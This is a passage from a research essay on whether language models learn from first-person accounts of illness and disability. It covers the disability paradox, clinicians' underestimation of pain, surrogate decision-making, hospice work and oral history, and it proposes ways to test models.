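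The models nearly always spread the total over every symptom. At totals from 15 to 24, at least 99 percent of their responses reported all of the first eight symptoms, compared with 47 to 62 percent of responses from real people with the same totals. Two real people's responses differed 3 to 8.6 times as much as two responses from the same model. The models also exaggerated the severity. Their median score was 12 when they were told they were mildly depressed, although mild depression covers scores from 5 to 9.

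The models tended to leave out less typical symptoms. On a questionnaire about physical symptoms, fainting spells appeared in 21 percent of the models' responses, compared with 76 percent of responses from people with the same total scores. A doctor who learned about patients from these models would expect almost every depressed person to have every standard symptom, and would be unprepared for many of the less typical ones.

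Human imitators did better than the models on one of these measures. In an earlier experiment, 39 uninjured students pretended to have been injured to get a tuition discount and filled in a questionnaire about trauma symptoms. They answered "not at all" about 90% as often as injured students with the same total scores, while the models did so at most 37% as often. The group was small, but the result suggests that the models have a problem beyond sounding like outsiders, because these students were outsiders too and knew that a suffering person doesn't have every symptom.

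*The Average Patient* explains part of the problem by noting that simulated patients can differ only because their prompts differ or because of chance. A prompt that names one of four levels of severity can distinguish at most four kinds of patient, and any other difference is random. Longer descriptions allow more variety, but models do not make full use of them. With 400 different client descriptions, only 43 to 68 percent of the answer sheets were distinct, compared with 97 to 98 percent for real people with the same totals.

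Larger models and step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem either. None of the 52 combinations of models and settings produced more than 57 percent of the variation found among real people. The best remedy was to give a model one real person's questionnaire answers and have it express them in an interview, which restored between half and two-thirds of the variation in the original answers. So current models can portray an unusual patient reasonably well when they are told what is unusual about her, but they seldom produce one from a diagnosis.

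### When members of a group disagree

All these comparisons need a standard, but members of a group often disagree about how they want to be portrayed. Bombieri and colleagues note that one disabled person may like being portrayed as resilient, while another may feel that this disrespects the pain they endure. The right standard depends on what the user wants to know.

Suppose 60 percent of a group like such portrayals and 40 percent dislike them. One model always gives the majority's view, and another gives each view as often as members hold it. If researchers score each answer by whether it matches a randomly chosen member, the first model is right 60 percent of the time and the second only 52 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), even though the first never gives the minority's view. If they instead compare the share of answers giving each view with the share of members who hold it, the second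 model matches the group exactly and the first is off by 40 percentage points.

When a user asks what life is like for people with spinal injuries, the range of answers those people give is a better standard than the average, which might describe hardly anyone. A good reply would describe the main reactions and, if known, roughly how common they are. When a user asks about one particular woman, the standard is what she says about her own life, and the model should ask her or admit that it doesn't know.

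Researchers also have to decide who belongs to a group. Wang and colleagues' category of impaired vision included both blind and colorblind people, whose lives can differ enormously. Some apparent disagreement within a group disappears when researchers divide the group more carefully, but each smaller group has fewer answers to compare.

Moral disagreements are harder because a view's popularity does not determine whether it is correct. If 30 percent of benefit applicants say a question is demeaning, they may have noticed something the others missed, or the assessor may have asked them differently. A reader cannot tell which from the percentage alone, so a model should also give the applicants' reasons, including uncommon ones.

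Asking members of a group to rate a model's portrayals of them would help catch mistakes, but their approval would not prove that a portrayal was accurate. Readers in Wu and Piper's study preferred GPT-4o's lessons to human-written ones, although GPT-4o's were more uniform. Disabled people might likewise prefer a polished, hopeful post to one that describes their own week.

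## The disability paradox as a test of testimony

Many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life, although most people without disabilities expect the opposite. Researchers call this the disability paradox. It is a good test of what a reader has learned from first-person accounts, because outsiders' estimates tend to be too low, and a reader who has learned from the accounts should give estimates close to disabled people's own reports. Surveys of disabled people are also a better standard than the forum posts that Bombieri and colleagues compared with generated ones, since surveys include people who would never post.

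### How wrong outsiders are

Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger described the paradox in 1999 after interviewing 153 people with a range of physical disabilities. Mavaddat, Sadler and colleagues (2021) report in *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* that 54.3 percent of those with moderate to serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent. Nearly half did not, so the finding does not show that disabled people are generally content.

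In *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*, Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2021) asked 714 practicing US doctors how the quality of life of people with significant disability compares with that of other people. Of these doctors, 82.4 percent said it was "a little worse" or "a lot worse", and 36.2 percent said that they or a relative had a significant disability.

These two figures don't prove that the doctors were mistaken. "A little worse" may be correct on average, and 54.3 percent may be lower than the figure for people without disabilities. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites studies in which people's well-being fell after they became disabled, sometimes permanently. To measure an error, researchers need to rate patients' experience and outsiders' expectations on the same scale.

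Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, obtained both. They recruited 49 people with kidney failure who spent about three hours on a dialysis machine three times a week, and 49 healthy people of similar age, race, sex and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at a random moment in every 90-minute or two-hour period of the day. After each beep, they recorded what their mood had been just before it, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). The researchers also asked for several estimates of mood, and had the healthy people imagine being on dialysis.

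| Average mood (−2 to 2) | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Remembered at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Estimated for a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagined for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined for life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

Healthy people thought that dialysis would lower their mood by 1.05 points compared with a typical week. The measured difference in mood between patients and healthy people was 0.13 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero with this many participants. The healthy people imagined that life on dialysis would be mostly unpleasant, but the patients reported that their lives were mostly pleasant.

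Only 35 percent of the patients the researchers approached agreed to take part, but those who refused gave a similar average on a short questionnaire (0.74). More seriously, the study included only patients who had been on dialysis for at least three months and excluded people with dementia, so it doesn't describe the first weeks of dialysis or the patients least able to speak for themselves. Mood is also only one part of a good life, since a patient can be cheerful on most days and still have lost a job she loved.

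### Three explanations

One possible cause is a *focusing illusion*. Someone who imagines paralysis thinks of the wheelchair and the stairs, and forgets that a paralyzed woman still has her friends, dinner and favorite programs. If this were the main cause, reminding people of the rest of life should improve their estimates. Peter Ubel and colleagues tried this in 2001 by having people think about many everyday activities before they estimated quality of life with a disability. The estimates did not improve, and Riis and colleagues cite this result as a reason to doubt the explanation.

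Another explanation is that outsiders do not foresee *adaptation*, in which people learn new skills, change their goals and stop being upset by things that once upset them. The dialysis study supports this explanation, but it also found that even patients underestimate their own adaptation. They believed they would have been much happier without kidney disease (1.16), but healthy people were not much happier than they were (0.83).

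A third explanation is that patients use the rating scale differently. After a month of nausea, a person may call an afternoon "very pleasant" when she would once have called it "slightly pleasant". If so, patients and healthy people could give the same rating to different moods, and outsiders might be right that patients feel worse.

Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout (2013), in *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, tried to separate the last two explanations by following 44 Dutch patients with recent spinal cord injuries. The patients valued their health in two ways. They marked a point on a line from death (0) to perfect health (1), and they did a time trade-off, saying how many of their remaining years they would give up to have perfect health. Someone who expects to live 20 more years and would give up 5 of them values her present health at 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A year is the same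 length before and after an injury, so this scale should be harder for patients to recalibrate.

| Average value | Time trade-off | Mark on a line |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after entering rehabilitation | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Forecast at that time for life at home | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Shortly before discharge | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| After discharge | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Later memory of health before discharge | 0.61 | 0.59 |

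The patients' time trade-off scores rose a great deal, which they had predicted fairly well, but their ratings on the line rose only slightly, less than they had predicted. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout conclude that newly injured people can anticipate adapting, and that the line is unreliable because people change how they use it.

If the patients had lowered their standards, they should later have rated their health before discharge higher than they did at the time. They rated it lower (0.59 against 0.67), which suggests that their standards had risen, unless they misremembered. So in this group, the change in how patients used the scale made adaptation look smaller and can't account for the adaptation they reported. The evidence is limited because a sample of 44 patients with widely varying answers is too small to rule out moderate errors in the average forecast, and because individual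 patients' forecasts were less accurate on the time trade-off than on the line.

Other patients do lower their standards. *Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies that used interviews or other qualitative methods to examine how ill people's judgments of their lives change. In one study, 54 percent of patients who had received a stem cell transplant indicated that they now judged their quality of life by a different standard, and some called their quality of life good considering what they had been through. Fifty-seven percent had changed their priorities, caring less about work and a tidy house and more about family and an hour in the garden.

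A change of priorities is very different from a change in how someone uses a scale. If a man now cares more about his grandchildren than about his garden fence, his life may be going better by his current standards, so this seems to be adaptation rather than a measurement error. Researchers disagree about whether even lowered standards should count as an error. Riis and colleagues could not rule out lowered standards in the dialysis study, but they note that the gap between patients and outsiders grows when the points on a scale are more clearly defined, which is the opposite of what one would expect if vague scales had caused it.

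Unforeseen adaptation therefore has the best support of the three, though shifting scales complicate the results to a degree that varies by study. A written account has an advantage over a score here. Schick-Makaroff and colleagues describe men treated for prostate cancer who left out urinary and sexual problems when rating their health because they didn't consider such problems part of it. They readily reported the problems when asked. Anyone with only their ratings would have assumed that the treatment had few side effects.

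### Conditions people do not get used to

People adapt to some conditions much better than to others. Jølstad (2023), in *Adaptation and illness severity*, names chronic pain and depression as two of the hardest to adapt to, and cites evidence that depressed patients rate their own condition as worse than the public does. On this evidence, outsiders underestimate how bad depression is rather than overestimating it. Jølstad mentions the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's explanation that people adapt when they stop paying attention to a steady situation, and that pain and depression prevent them from doing so.

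The woman with the spinal injury has a condition of each kind. She may get used to the wheelchair in a year or two, while the burning in her legs continues to wake her. A reader who had learned only that "people adapt" would wrongly expect her to get used to the burning too.

Adaptation can also fail after years of success. In one study that Schick-Makaroff and colleagues review, people on dialysis first described themselves as thriving. As their health declined, they spoke of surviving and cared more about not being a burden. Some eventually decided their lives no longer met their own standard and stopped treatment, knowing they would die.

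Quality of life can also mean too many things for one number to capture. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) progressively paralyzes the body and kills most patients within five years of diagnosis. According to *Towards clinical application of implantable brain–computer interfaces for people with late-stage ALS*, quality-of-life scores usually fall as the disease progresses if the questions are about health and physical ability, but can stay high if they are about overall well-being. Part of the paradox may therefore come from comparing answers to different questions.

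Pols and Limburg (2015), in *A Matter of Taste?*, go further and doubt that a questionnaire can show whether a treatment improves such a life. They interviewed 11 Dutch people with ALS who were living with a feeding tube or considering one. Some refused the tube because they felt it disfigured them, and others did not care how it looked. The same person could see the tube as a sign of decline after the diagnosis and later as a relief from spending all day trying to swallow. Researchers had planned a trial in which some patients would choose when to get a tube and doctors would choose for the others. Patients refused to enroll, mostly because they did not feel ready for a tube and did not want to risk a doctor deciding for them.

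This criticism is convincing about treatments that people value differently, since an average score for "life with a feeding tube" would combine people who want opposite things. It is less convincing against the comparison between patients and outsiders, because Riis and colleagues asked both groups one narrow question about mood.

### Do contented people only want what they can have?

Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* if it has adjusted to what is available, as when the fox in Aesop's fable decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen used the idea to argue that governments shouldn't distribute goods by happiness alone, because a very poor person may have learned to be content with almost nothing. A critic could say the same of disabled people and conclude that their reports show how well they have resigned themselves to a bad life.

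The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes rejects this use of the idea. In *The Minority Body* (2016), she argues that disability makes a person different but does not by itself make her worse off, although other people's treatment of her may. A critic who calls a disabled woman's contentment adaptive must already believe that disability is bad for her, which is the point in dispute. Barnes compares disabled people with gay people in a hostile society, many of whom are glad to be gay even though their lives would be easier if they were straight. Few philosophers would now dismiss this as sour grapes. She also thinks it is unjust to ignore disabled people's accounts of their own lives because they are disabled.

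Her argument puts the burden of proof on the critic, though it does not show that every report of contentment is reliable. Some kinds of adaptation are easier to distrust than others. Jølstad's list, taken from Paul Menzel and colleagues, includes learning new skills and choosing new goals, but also denying that anything is wrong and forgetting what good health was like. Polly Mitchell argues that adaptation to illness mostly does not involve adaptive preferences, and warns against "denial of testimony". Jølstad takes no side on this and points out that even denial reduces suffering. A poor person is better off happy than miserable, whatever made her happy.

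The objection also applies more to some statements than to others. "I would refuse a cure" expresses a preference, and a critic can ask how the speaker came to have it. But "I was in a good mood at ten past four" reports a mood, and it could be true even if the speaker had adapted for bad reasons. When the woman writes that most of her days are ordinary, she is mainly reporting what her days are like.

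Whether the woman is content is a separate question from what others owe her. Jessica Begon, whom Jølstad also discusses, distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to someone's well-being from those that are a poor guide to what that person is entitled to. The woman's insurer could not excuse a five-month delay by pointing out that she now has good days. A reader who took her happiness as evidence that nobody had wronged her would miss the moral part of her post.

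### Whether hearing from people helps

Outsiders can correct part of the error without hearing anyone's testimony. In 2005, Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson reported an exercise in which people recalled an upsetting event from at least six months earlier and considered how their feelings about it had changed. They then considered how their feelings about paraplegia might change in the same way. Afterwards, they gave higher estimates of quality of life with paraplegia than before. This is further evidence that outsiders make the error partly because they don't foresee adaptation. It also fits Yuri Cath's account of how readers use their own past, since everyone has some experience of recovering from an upsetting event to draw on.

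People can predict their own feelings about an event more accurately from a stranger's report than by imagining it. In an experiment that Daniel Gilbert and colleagues published in 2009, undergraduate women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and a profile he had written. Others saw only how much another woman, whom they did not know, had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman then met the man and rated the date. Those who had seen the other woman's rating made errors about half as large as those who had seen the photograph and profile. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them, had the same result. Most participants nevertheless believed that information about the event would be more useful than someone else's reaction to it.

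This is encouraging for testimony, but a short date is much less alarming than paralysis, and the stranger was a student at the same university who supplied a rating rather than a story. A vivid account of the first month in hospital might make a reader imagine that month in more detail and become even more pessimistic. The closest thing to the stranger's rating in the woman's post is the sentence near the end about her ordinary days, which a reader may remember less well than the scene at the bedside.

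Neither experiment used accounts by disabled people, so neither shows that reading such accounts corrects the error. Doctors' views suggest that contact alone is not enough. Doctors hear patients describe their lives every week, yet more than four in five told Iezzoni and colleagues that disabled people's lives are worse. But doctors mostly meet people when they are unwell, and an appointment about an infection seldom includes an account of an ordinary day, so the testimony they hear may be true but a biased sample.

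### What models may have learned

A language model could have the same problem. If people in distress are more likely to post, as the selection formula allows, forum text will be bleaker than survey answers. A healthy person who imagines paralysis pictures something like the first month, and a support forum may contain far more about the first month than about the fifth year. The model could then make the same estimate as outsiders, even though it learned from disabled people's own accounts. It also learns from what outsiders write. Bombieri and colleagues note that the media often present disabled people's lives as a tragedy or a burden, or use them to inspire others.

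But training text also contains research on the disability paradox and essays by disabled people who are tired of pity. Most current models can probably explain the paradox when a user names it. That is weak evidence that they apply it when a doctor asks what a patient's life will be like.

No published study seems to compare models' estimates of disabled people's quality of life with disabled people's own reports. Bombieri and Rospocher's survey of simulated disabled Americans did not include that comparison. The nearest evidence is about health. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models short profiles of 64,000 people from 64 countries, with details such as income, health and employment, and asked how satisfied each person was with life. They then compared the models' answers with the people's own answers in the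 World Values Survey.

People in poor health were less satisfied than others, but the models expected an even larger difference. This is the same mistake outsiders make, although the study measured self-rated health rather than disability. The two can differ widely. Mavaddat and colleagues interviewed eight stroke survivors who had significant disabilities but called their health good or excellent, and seven who had minimal disabilities but called it fair or poor. A paralyzed woman who feels well would have counted as healthy in the survey. The models were also small or are now old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

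The models gave too little weight to how much freedom people felt they had in their lives. This error could matter as much as exaggerating the effect of illness. Of two men with the same injury, one may decide when he gets up and the other may wait in bed until a care worker arrives. A model that attributed both men's moods to the injury would overlook the second man's lack of freedom, which other people could put right.

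Giving a model a single fact only partly corrects such errors. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues told Claude that people in sub-Saharan countries are less satisfied on average, its predictions for those countries improved, but a gap remained and its predictions for other regions changed too. Telling a model that disabled people are happier than outsiders think might likewise raise its estimates for people with chronic pain or depression. The published version, *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025), concludes that models should not replace people's own reports.

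Newer models may closely share the public's view of a good life. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, showed GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. That is a success for most purposes, but if the model also agrees with the public about disability, it will share the public's mistaken view of life with a disability.

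### How to test a model

A direct test would need both conditions that outsiders think are worse to live with than they are, such as paraplegia and kidney failure treated with dialysis, and conditions that outsiders underestimate, such as depression. It could also include chronic pain, which people find hard to get used to. If the test used only the first group, a model could do well just by giving cheerful answers, as post-training may have taught it to do.

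Researchers would first survey patients, including some in their first months with the condition and some who had lived with it for years. The answers should be new, because a model may have memorized published figures. The patients would report their mood at random moments, rate their satisfaction with life, and complete a time trade-off. Healthy people, doctors, and the model would then estimate the patients' average answers. Their questions would not mention a paradox, and would also ask how many patients in a hundred would call their lives good, because a model can match an average while failing to account for patients who are miserable.

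The results could be expressed as the share of the outsiders' error that the model avoids:

*correction = (model's estimate − outsiders' estimate) ÷ (patients' average − outsiders' estimate)*

A score of 0 means the model agrees with outsiders, and 1 means it agrees with patients. A score above 1 means it overshoots the patients' answer, and a negative score means it is wrong in the same direction as outsiders, but by more. The table applies this score to three imaginary models. The dialysis figures for outsiders (−0.38) and patients (0.70) come from Riis and colleagues. The depression figures (0 and −0.50) are made up.

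| Model | Estimate for dialysis | Correction | Estimate for depression | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats outsiders' views | −0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheerful about everything | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Has learned from patients | 0.60 | 0.91 | −0.45 | 0.90 |

If researchers tested only dialysis, the cheerful model would look almost as well informed as the third one.

A high score on both kinds of condition would show that a model was well informed, but not that it had learned from testimony, since its knowledge could have come from published research. Researchers could test this by again comparing two otherwise identical models, one of them trained without first-person accounts of these conditions. If the model without the accounts did clearly worse, the other model had learned something from them. If both did equally well, the research literature or some other text was enough.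 If the model with the accounts did worse, forum posts had moved its answers closer to those of people who don't have the conditions.

The same survey could test whether a single account helps people. Half of the healthy participants would read one patient's description of an ordinary week before giving their estimates, and the researchers would give the same description to the model. They should pick the patient at random from those surveyed, because choosing a post from a forum would bring the selection bias back.

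Ratings alone would miss what patients think others have done wrong, so the survey should also ask patients what they most want other people to change, and ask the outsiders and the model to predict their answers. For example, a paralyzed woman might most want doctors to talk to her, while healthy people might guess that she most wants more ramps.

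## Clinicians, hospice workers and oral historians

A nurse who has never had a kidney stone may have listened to hundreds of people who have. Much of what she knows about the pain comes from them, although she can also see their faces and has had pains of her own. Doctors, hospice workers and oral historians learn about suffering in a similar way. Researchers have compared some of these listeners' judgments with sufferers' own reports, which gives a rough idea of how much anyone can learn from other people's accounts.

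### How clinicians rate pain

A proxy report is one person's judgment of another person's state. In a typical study of pain, a patient and a nurse each rate the patient's pain from 0 to 10, usually without seeing the other's answer. Researchers published 80 such comparisons between 1990 and 2016, covering 20,496 patients. Professionals rated the pain lower than patients did in 62 of them, about the same in 17, and higher in one. The gap tended to widen as the pain got worse.

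A small difference in average pain ratings can hide a larger one among the patients in the most pain. *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians* compared 77 pairs of ratings from an emergency department. Patients' ratings averaged 7.0 and physicians' 6.3, but patients rated their pain as severe (8 or more) in 48.1 percent of cases and physicians in only 26.0 percent.

In *Underestimation of Pain by Health-Care Providers*, Prkachin, Solomon and Ross (2007) separate two kinds of error. A nurse with a strong *bias* rates everyone's pain too low, while one with poor *sensitivity* can't tell which patients are in more pain. Nurses in a well-known 1983 study had both problems, since their ratings were lower overall than the patients' own and correlated with them at only 0.38. Bias is easier to correct, because a nurse who knows her ratings are usually two points too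 low can add two points, but no such adjustment would tell her which of two quiet patients needs help first.

Patients' own ratings are also imperfect. Some people quoted in *How and Why Patient Concerns Influence Pain Reporting* deliberately give low numbers because they think they tolerate pain better than others, or because they assume the doctor knows best. If many patients do this, clinicians underestimate pain by even more than the studies suggest. The gap would be smaller if many patients exaggerated in order to be taken seriously.

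Clinicians also miss whole symptoms. In 2015, Massimo Di Maio and colleagues compared doctors' and patients' reports of six side effects, such as nausea and diarrhea, from 1,090 people in three trials of cancer treatments. Doctors had failed to record 41 to 74 percent of the cases that patients reported, depending on the side effect. Asking patients directly can improve survival. In a trial that Ethan Basch and colleagues reported in 2017, 766 people with advanced cancer either received usual care alone or also reported their symptoms regularly by computer, which alerted a nurse if a symptom was severe or getting worse. Those who reported their symptoms lived for a median of 31.2 months, compared with 26.0 months for the others.

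### More experience, lower ratings

Experience seems to widen the gap more often than narrow it. More experienced burn nurses tended to underestimate pain, while less experienced ones tended to overestimate it. Prkachin and colleagues cite other studies with similar results, but also four that found no effect of experience. According to *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network*, the underestimation begins while future clinicians are still at university.

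One popular explanation is that clinicians' frame of reference changes. A nurse who has worked with severe burns may rate the pain of a broken wrist as a 4, while the patient, who has never felt anything worse, rates it as an 8. Their ratings would differ partly because they use the scale differently, a problem that also complicates research on the disability paradox.

An experiment by Prkachin and two colleagues supports this explanation. Participants watched short clips of people with shoulder pain and judged whether each face showed pain. Before each clip, some of them saw one, five or ten examples of strong pain, and others saw none. Those who had seen more examples were just as good at telling painful expressions from neutral ones, but less willing to call an expression painful.

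The kind of experience matters as well. In another study with videos of shoulder patients, physical and occupational therapists underestimated the patients' pain more than people with little experience of pain. People who had lived with someone in chronic pain underestimated it least. They may have learned from seeing what happened after the appointment, when the person couldn't lift a saucepan, or from being told they were wrong. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

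Clinicians partly discount what patients tell them about their pain. Doctors and nurses who saw only the patients' faces rated the pain about 4 points too low on a 15-point scale. A second group also saw each patient's own rating, which was the right answer, but still rated the pain 2.5 points too low. A third group saw the same information and was warned that some of the patients were faking to obtain opioids. Their ratings were about 3.5 points too low. The warning made clinicians believe every patient less, including those who were telling the truth. Warning a language model that some forum posts are invented could similarly lead it to discount all of them.

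### Predicting what a patient would want

When a patient is unconscious, doctors often ask a relative what treatment she would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients and their representatives separately answered questions about imaginary emergencies. In 19,526 paired answers, the representatives were right 68 percent of the time. Those whom patients had chosen themselves did no better than next of kin. Doctors do worse than relatives in several studies, according to Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*

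These percentages can look better than they are. Druley, Ditto and colleagues (1993), in *Physicians' Predictions of Elderly Outpatients' Preferences for Life-Sustaining Treatment*, had 17 doctors predict whether 57 of their patients would want resuscitation or tube feeding if they were in a coma or had severe dementia. For resuscitation in a coma, 12 patients wanted it (counting those who were unsure) and the doctors predicted that 10 would. The doctors were right about 72 percent of the patients. But if they had assigned their ten "yes" predictions at random, the expected agreement would have been:

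*(12 × 10 + 45 × 47) ÷ 57² = 69 percent*

The doctors knew roughly how many patients would want treatment but could barely predict which ones. The same was true of the other three decisions. GPT-4.1 had the same weakness after fine-tuning on survey answers.

Druley and colleagues then let each doctor interview the patient and check the predictions. Doctors were right about 45 percent of the decisions in their first interviews and 80 percent by their third. Trainees were more accurate than senior doctors (71 against 61 percent), and knowing a patient for longer didn't help. Feedback therefore seems to improve accuracy much more than experience alone. But the doctors may mainly have learned which answer was most common. As they interviewed more patients, they became more likely to predict that the next one would refuse tube feeding, and a doctor who had predicted "no" to everything would have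 been right 77 percent of the time.

Simple rules have done surprisingly well in other studies too. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that predicts people want lifesaving treatment only if they have at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases and relatives in 78.4 percent of the same cases, which were easier than average. Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000), in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, likewise found that the most common preference predicted the choices of 401 outpatients as accurately as the people they had chosen to speak for them. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), statistical models trained on data from 1,811 Swiss adults predicted whether a person would want resuscitation with up to 70.6 percent accuracy,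 better than the person's partner.

Language models can also predict people's treatment choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4, now an old model, samples of people's choices between treatments, and it predicted their other choices about 70 percent of the time. The tasks differ too much to compare its accuracy with that of relatives.

A rule based on the usual answer is wrong about everyone who wants something unusual, and it would have failed all 12 patients who wanted or might have wanted resuscitation in a coma. A daughter who knows her father well might get his answer right, but on average relatives have not been more accurate than the rule, despite their closeness to the patient.

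It is less clear whether talking helps. The 2006 review found no benefit from earlier discussions, and *I Wish I Knew* reports that they mainly make relatives less likely to answer "I don't know". However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with clearly higher accuracy, and another in which relatives did better after listening to a member of the research team ask the patient about her values. The outside questioner may matter because a family that talks about "not wanting to be a vegetable" may never find out whether the mother would accept a feeding tube for a month.

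### Narrative medicine

Rita Charon, a doctor and literary scholar at Columbia University, introduced narrative medicine around 2000 to make clinicians better listeners. Participants read a story or poem closely, write briefly about their own work, and discuss what they wrote. Charon also has medical students keep a "parallel chart", where they write in ordinary language about things that don't belong in the hospital record.

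The official record of the woman with the spinal injury might read "prognosis discussed, husband present". In a parallel chart, a student might write "He explained it to her husband, and she looked at the ceiling the whole time." Both are true, but only the second would help another doctor see what went wrong.

Most of the evidence for the training concerns the people who take it. Milota, van Thiel and van Delden reviewed 36 articles in 2019 and concluded that narrative medicine can improve students' attitudes, knowledge and skills, but they found no clear evidence that it changes how students later behave with patients. Many of the studies relied on participants' own ratings, and a doctor who feels more empathetic may still misjudge what a patient feels. Training clinicians to recognize facial expressions of pain has been tested more directly, by comparing their ratings with patients' own.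 The training brought the ratings closer together, but clinicians still underestimated the pain.

A language model has in effect read more first-person accounts than any medical student, but it can't follow the reading with a ward round, where a student can look for what a poem made her notice.

### What hospice work teaches and costs

Hospice workers care for people who are expected to die within months, and they often have more time to listen than hospital staff. They hear about things patients may hide from a busy doctor, such as dreams in which a dead mother visits, which a doctor might take for delirium. Christopher Kerr and colleagues at a hospice in Buffalo, New York, interviewed 59 dying patients about such dreams and visions, daily where possible. In results published in 2014, 88 percent described at least one, and those about people who had died were generally more comforting than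 those about the living. Staff who know this can ask a patient about a dream before trying to stop it with medication.

Long exposure to dying can also change the workers. In 2011, Shane Sinclair reported on interviews with 30 people who worked in or led end-of-life care in Canada. Many believed the work had taught them to live in the present and think more deeply about their own lives. The interviews are good evidence of what these people value in the work, but they can't show that these people understand dying better than others.

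Clinicians and hospice workers can develop burnout and compassion fatigue, which is a loss of the ability to respond to other people's distress. A 2011 review by Pereira and colleagues found that burnout did not seem to be higher in end-of-life care than in other kinds of healthcare. Prkachin and colleagues report that clinicians often describe becoming "numb" as they gain skill, and suggest that numbness may help them work under emotional strain. A nurse who fully felt every patient's pain might be unable to change a dressing. But numbness may also delay pain relief, and the evidence on whether underestimating pain harms patients is mixed. In one study, cancer patients received worse pain treatment when their doctors misjudged their pain, while in another, back patients improved more when their physiotherapist had underestimated it.

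Caring about a patient can distort judgment too. Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont (2000) asked 343 doctors how long 468 patients entering hospices would live. The doctors were too optimistic about 63 percent of them, and the longer they had known a patient, the less accurate they were.

A language model doesn't burn out from processing accounts, but it might still have a version of the clinicians' problem if severe accounts change how it judges milder ones. Researchers could test this by putting ten descriptions of extreme pain in a prompt and asking the model to rate a moderate one, then asking again without them.

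### What a wrong memory can teach

Oral historians record people's memories of events, often decades later, so they have had to decide how to handle mistakes. The Italian oral historian Alessandro Portelli wrote about Luigi Trastulli, a young steelworker whom police killed in Terni in 1949, during a protest against Italy's joining NATO. Many of the people Portelli interviewed placed the death in 1953, during street fighting over mass layoffs at the steelworks.

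Portelli treated the wrong date as evidence of what the death meant to the workers, rather than just a failure of memory. They had felt humiliated because they had been unable to respond to the killing, and a brief protest about a treaty seemed too small a cause for it. Moving the death to 1953 made it part of a struggle for their jobs in which they had fought back. Portelli could interpret the date this way only because he knew the right one from other sources. Anyone who had only the interviews would have learned a false date and missed what it revealed about the workers.

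The best-known dispute about such a mistake concerns Auschwitz. The psychiatrist Dori Laub, who had survived the Holocaust as a child and helped found a video archive of survivors' testimony at Yale, described it in *Testimony* (1992), a book he wrote with Shoshana Felman. A woman recalling the prisoners' uprising of October 1944 said she had seen four chimneys explode. Historians who watched the recording at a conference objected that only one chimney had been destroyed. They thought her account was unreliable and that Holocaust deniers could use the error to discredit everything else.

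Laub replied that the woman was testifying to something more important than the number of chimneys. Prisoners had fought back in a place where resistance had seemed impossible, and she had seen it happen. He also thought the historians' questions could have stopped her from telling what she did know. In the interview she had described her work sorting the belongings of people who had been killed. Laub asked whether she knew the name of her work group, and when she didn't, he let the subject drop.

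The historians needed the correct number, and her memory was poor evidence for it. But Laub was right that one error does not refute the rest of her testimony. The size of the error suggests how astonishing the explosion was to her, though this part of his interpretation is harder to check, because people can also misremember a number for no particular reason. A listener can also introduce errors when retelling testimony. In 2008, the literary scholar Thomas Trezise questioned how accurately Laub had retold hers, and Laub defended his account.

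A chatbot could fail this woman by repeating as fact that four chimneys exploded, or by correcting her and ignoring what she was trying to tell it. A better answer would give the historical number where it matters and present the four chimneys as her memory.

### Who decides what a story means

In *A Shared Authority* (1990), the American historian Michael Frisch argued that an interview has two authors. The historian chooses the questions and knows the wider history, but the person interviewed has usually interpreted her own life already. In Frisch's view, the two share authority over the result from the start, so a historian who treats the interview as raw material misdescribes it.

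The folklorist Katherine Borland recorded her grandmother's story about betting on a horse race in 1944 against her father's advice, and interpreted it as a woman's struggle for independence among men. When her grandmother read the essay, she objected that the story was now Borland's and no longer her own. They talked it over, and Borland published the disagreement along with the story. Without the objection, readers could not have known that the teller rejected Borland's plausible feminist reading.

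Even if Borland's grandmother underestimated how much being a woman had affected her life, her reply gave Borland evidence she could not have got by studying the recording more closely.

### Which of these practices a model has

Four practices help these listeners learn more than they would from a single telling. They ask follow-up questions, which bring out what the teller thought too obvious or too shameful to mention. They stay silent after an answer to give her time to add something she was unsure about. They also return the account to her so she can correct misreadings, and check it against records to find errors of fact.

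| Practice | During training | In conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | No, though the corpus contains other people's interviews | Yes, if the model asks |
| Silence | No | Hardly at all |
| Returning the account to its teller | No | Yes, but only with the current user |
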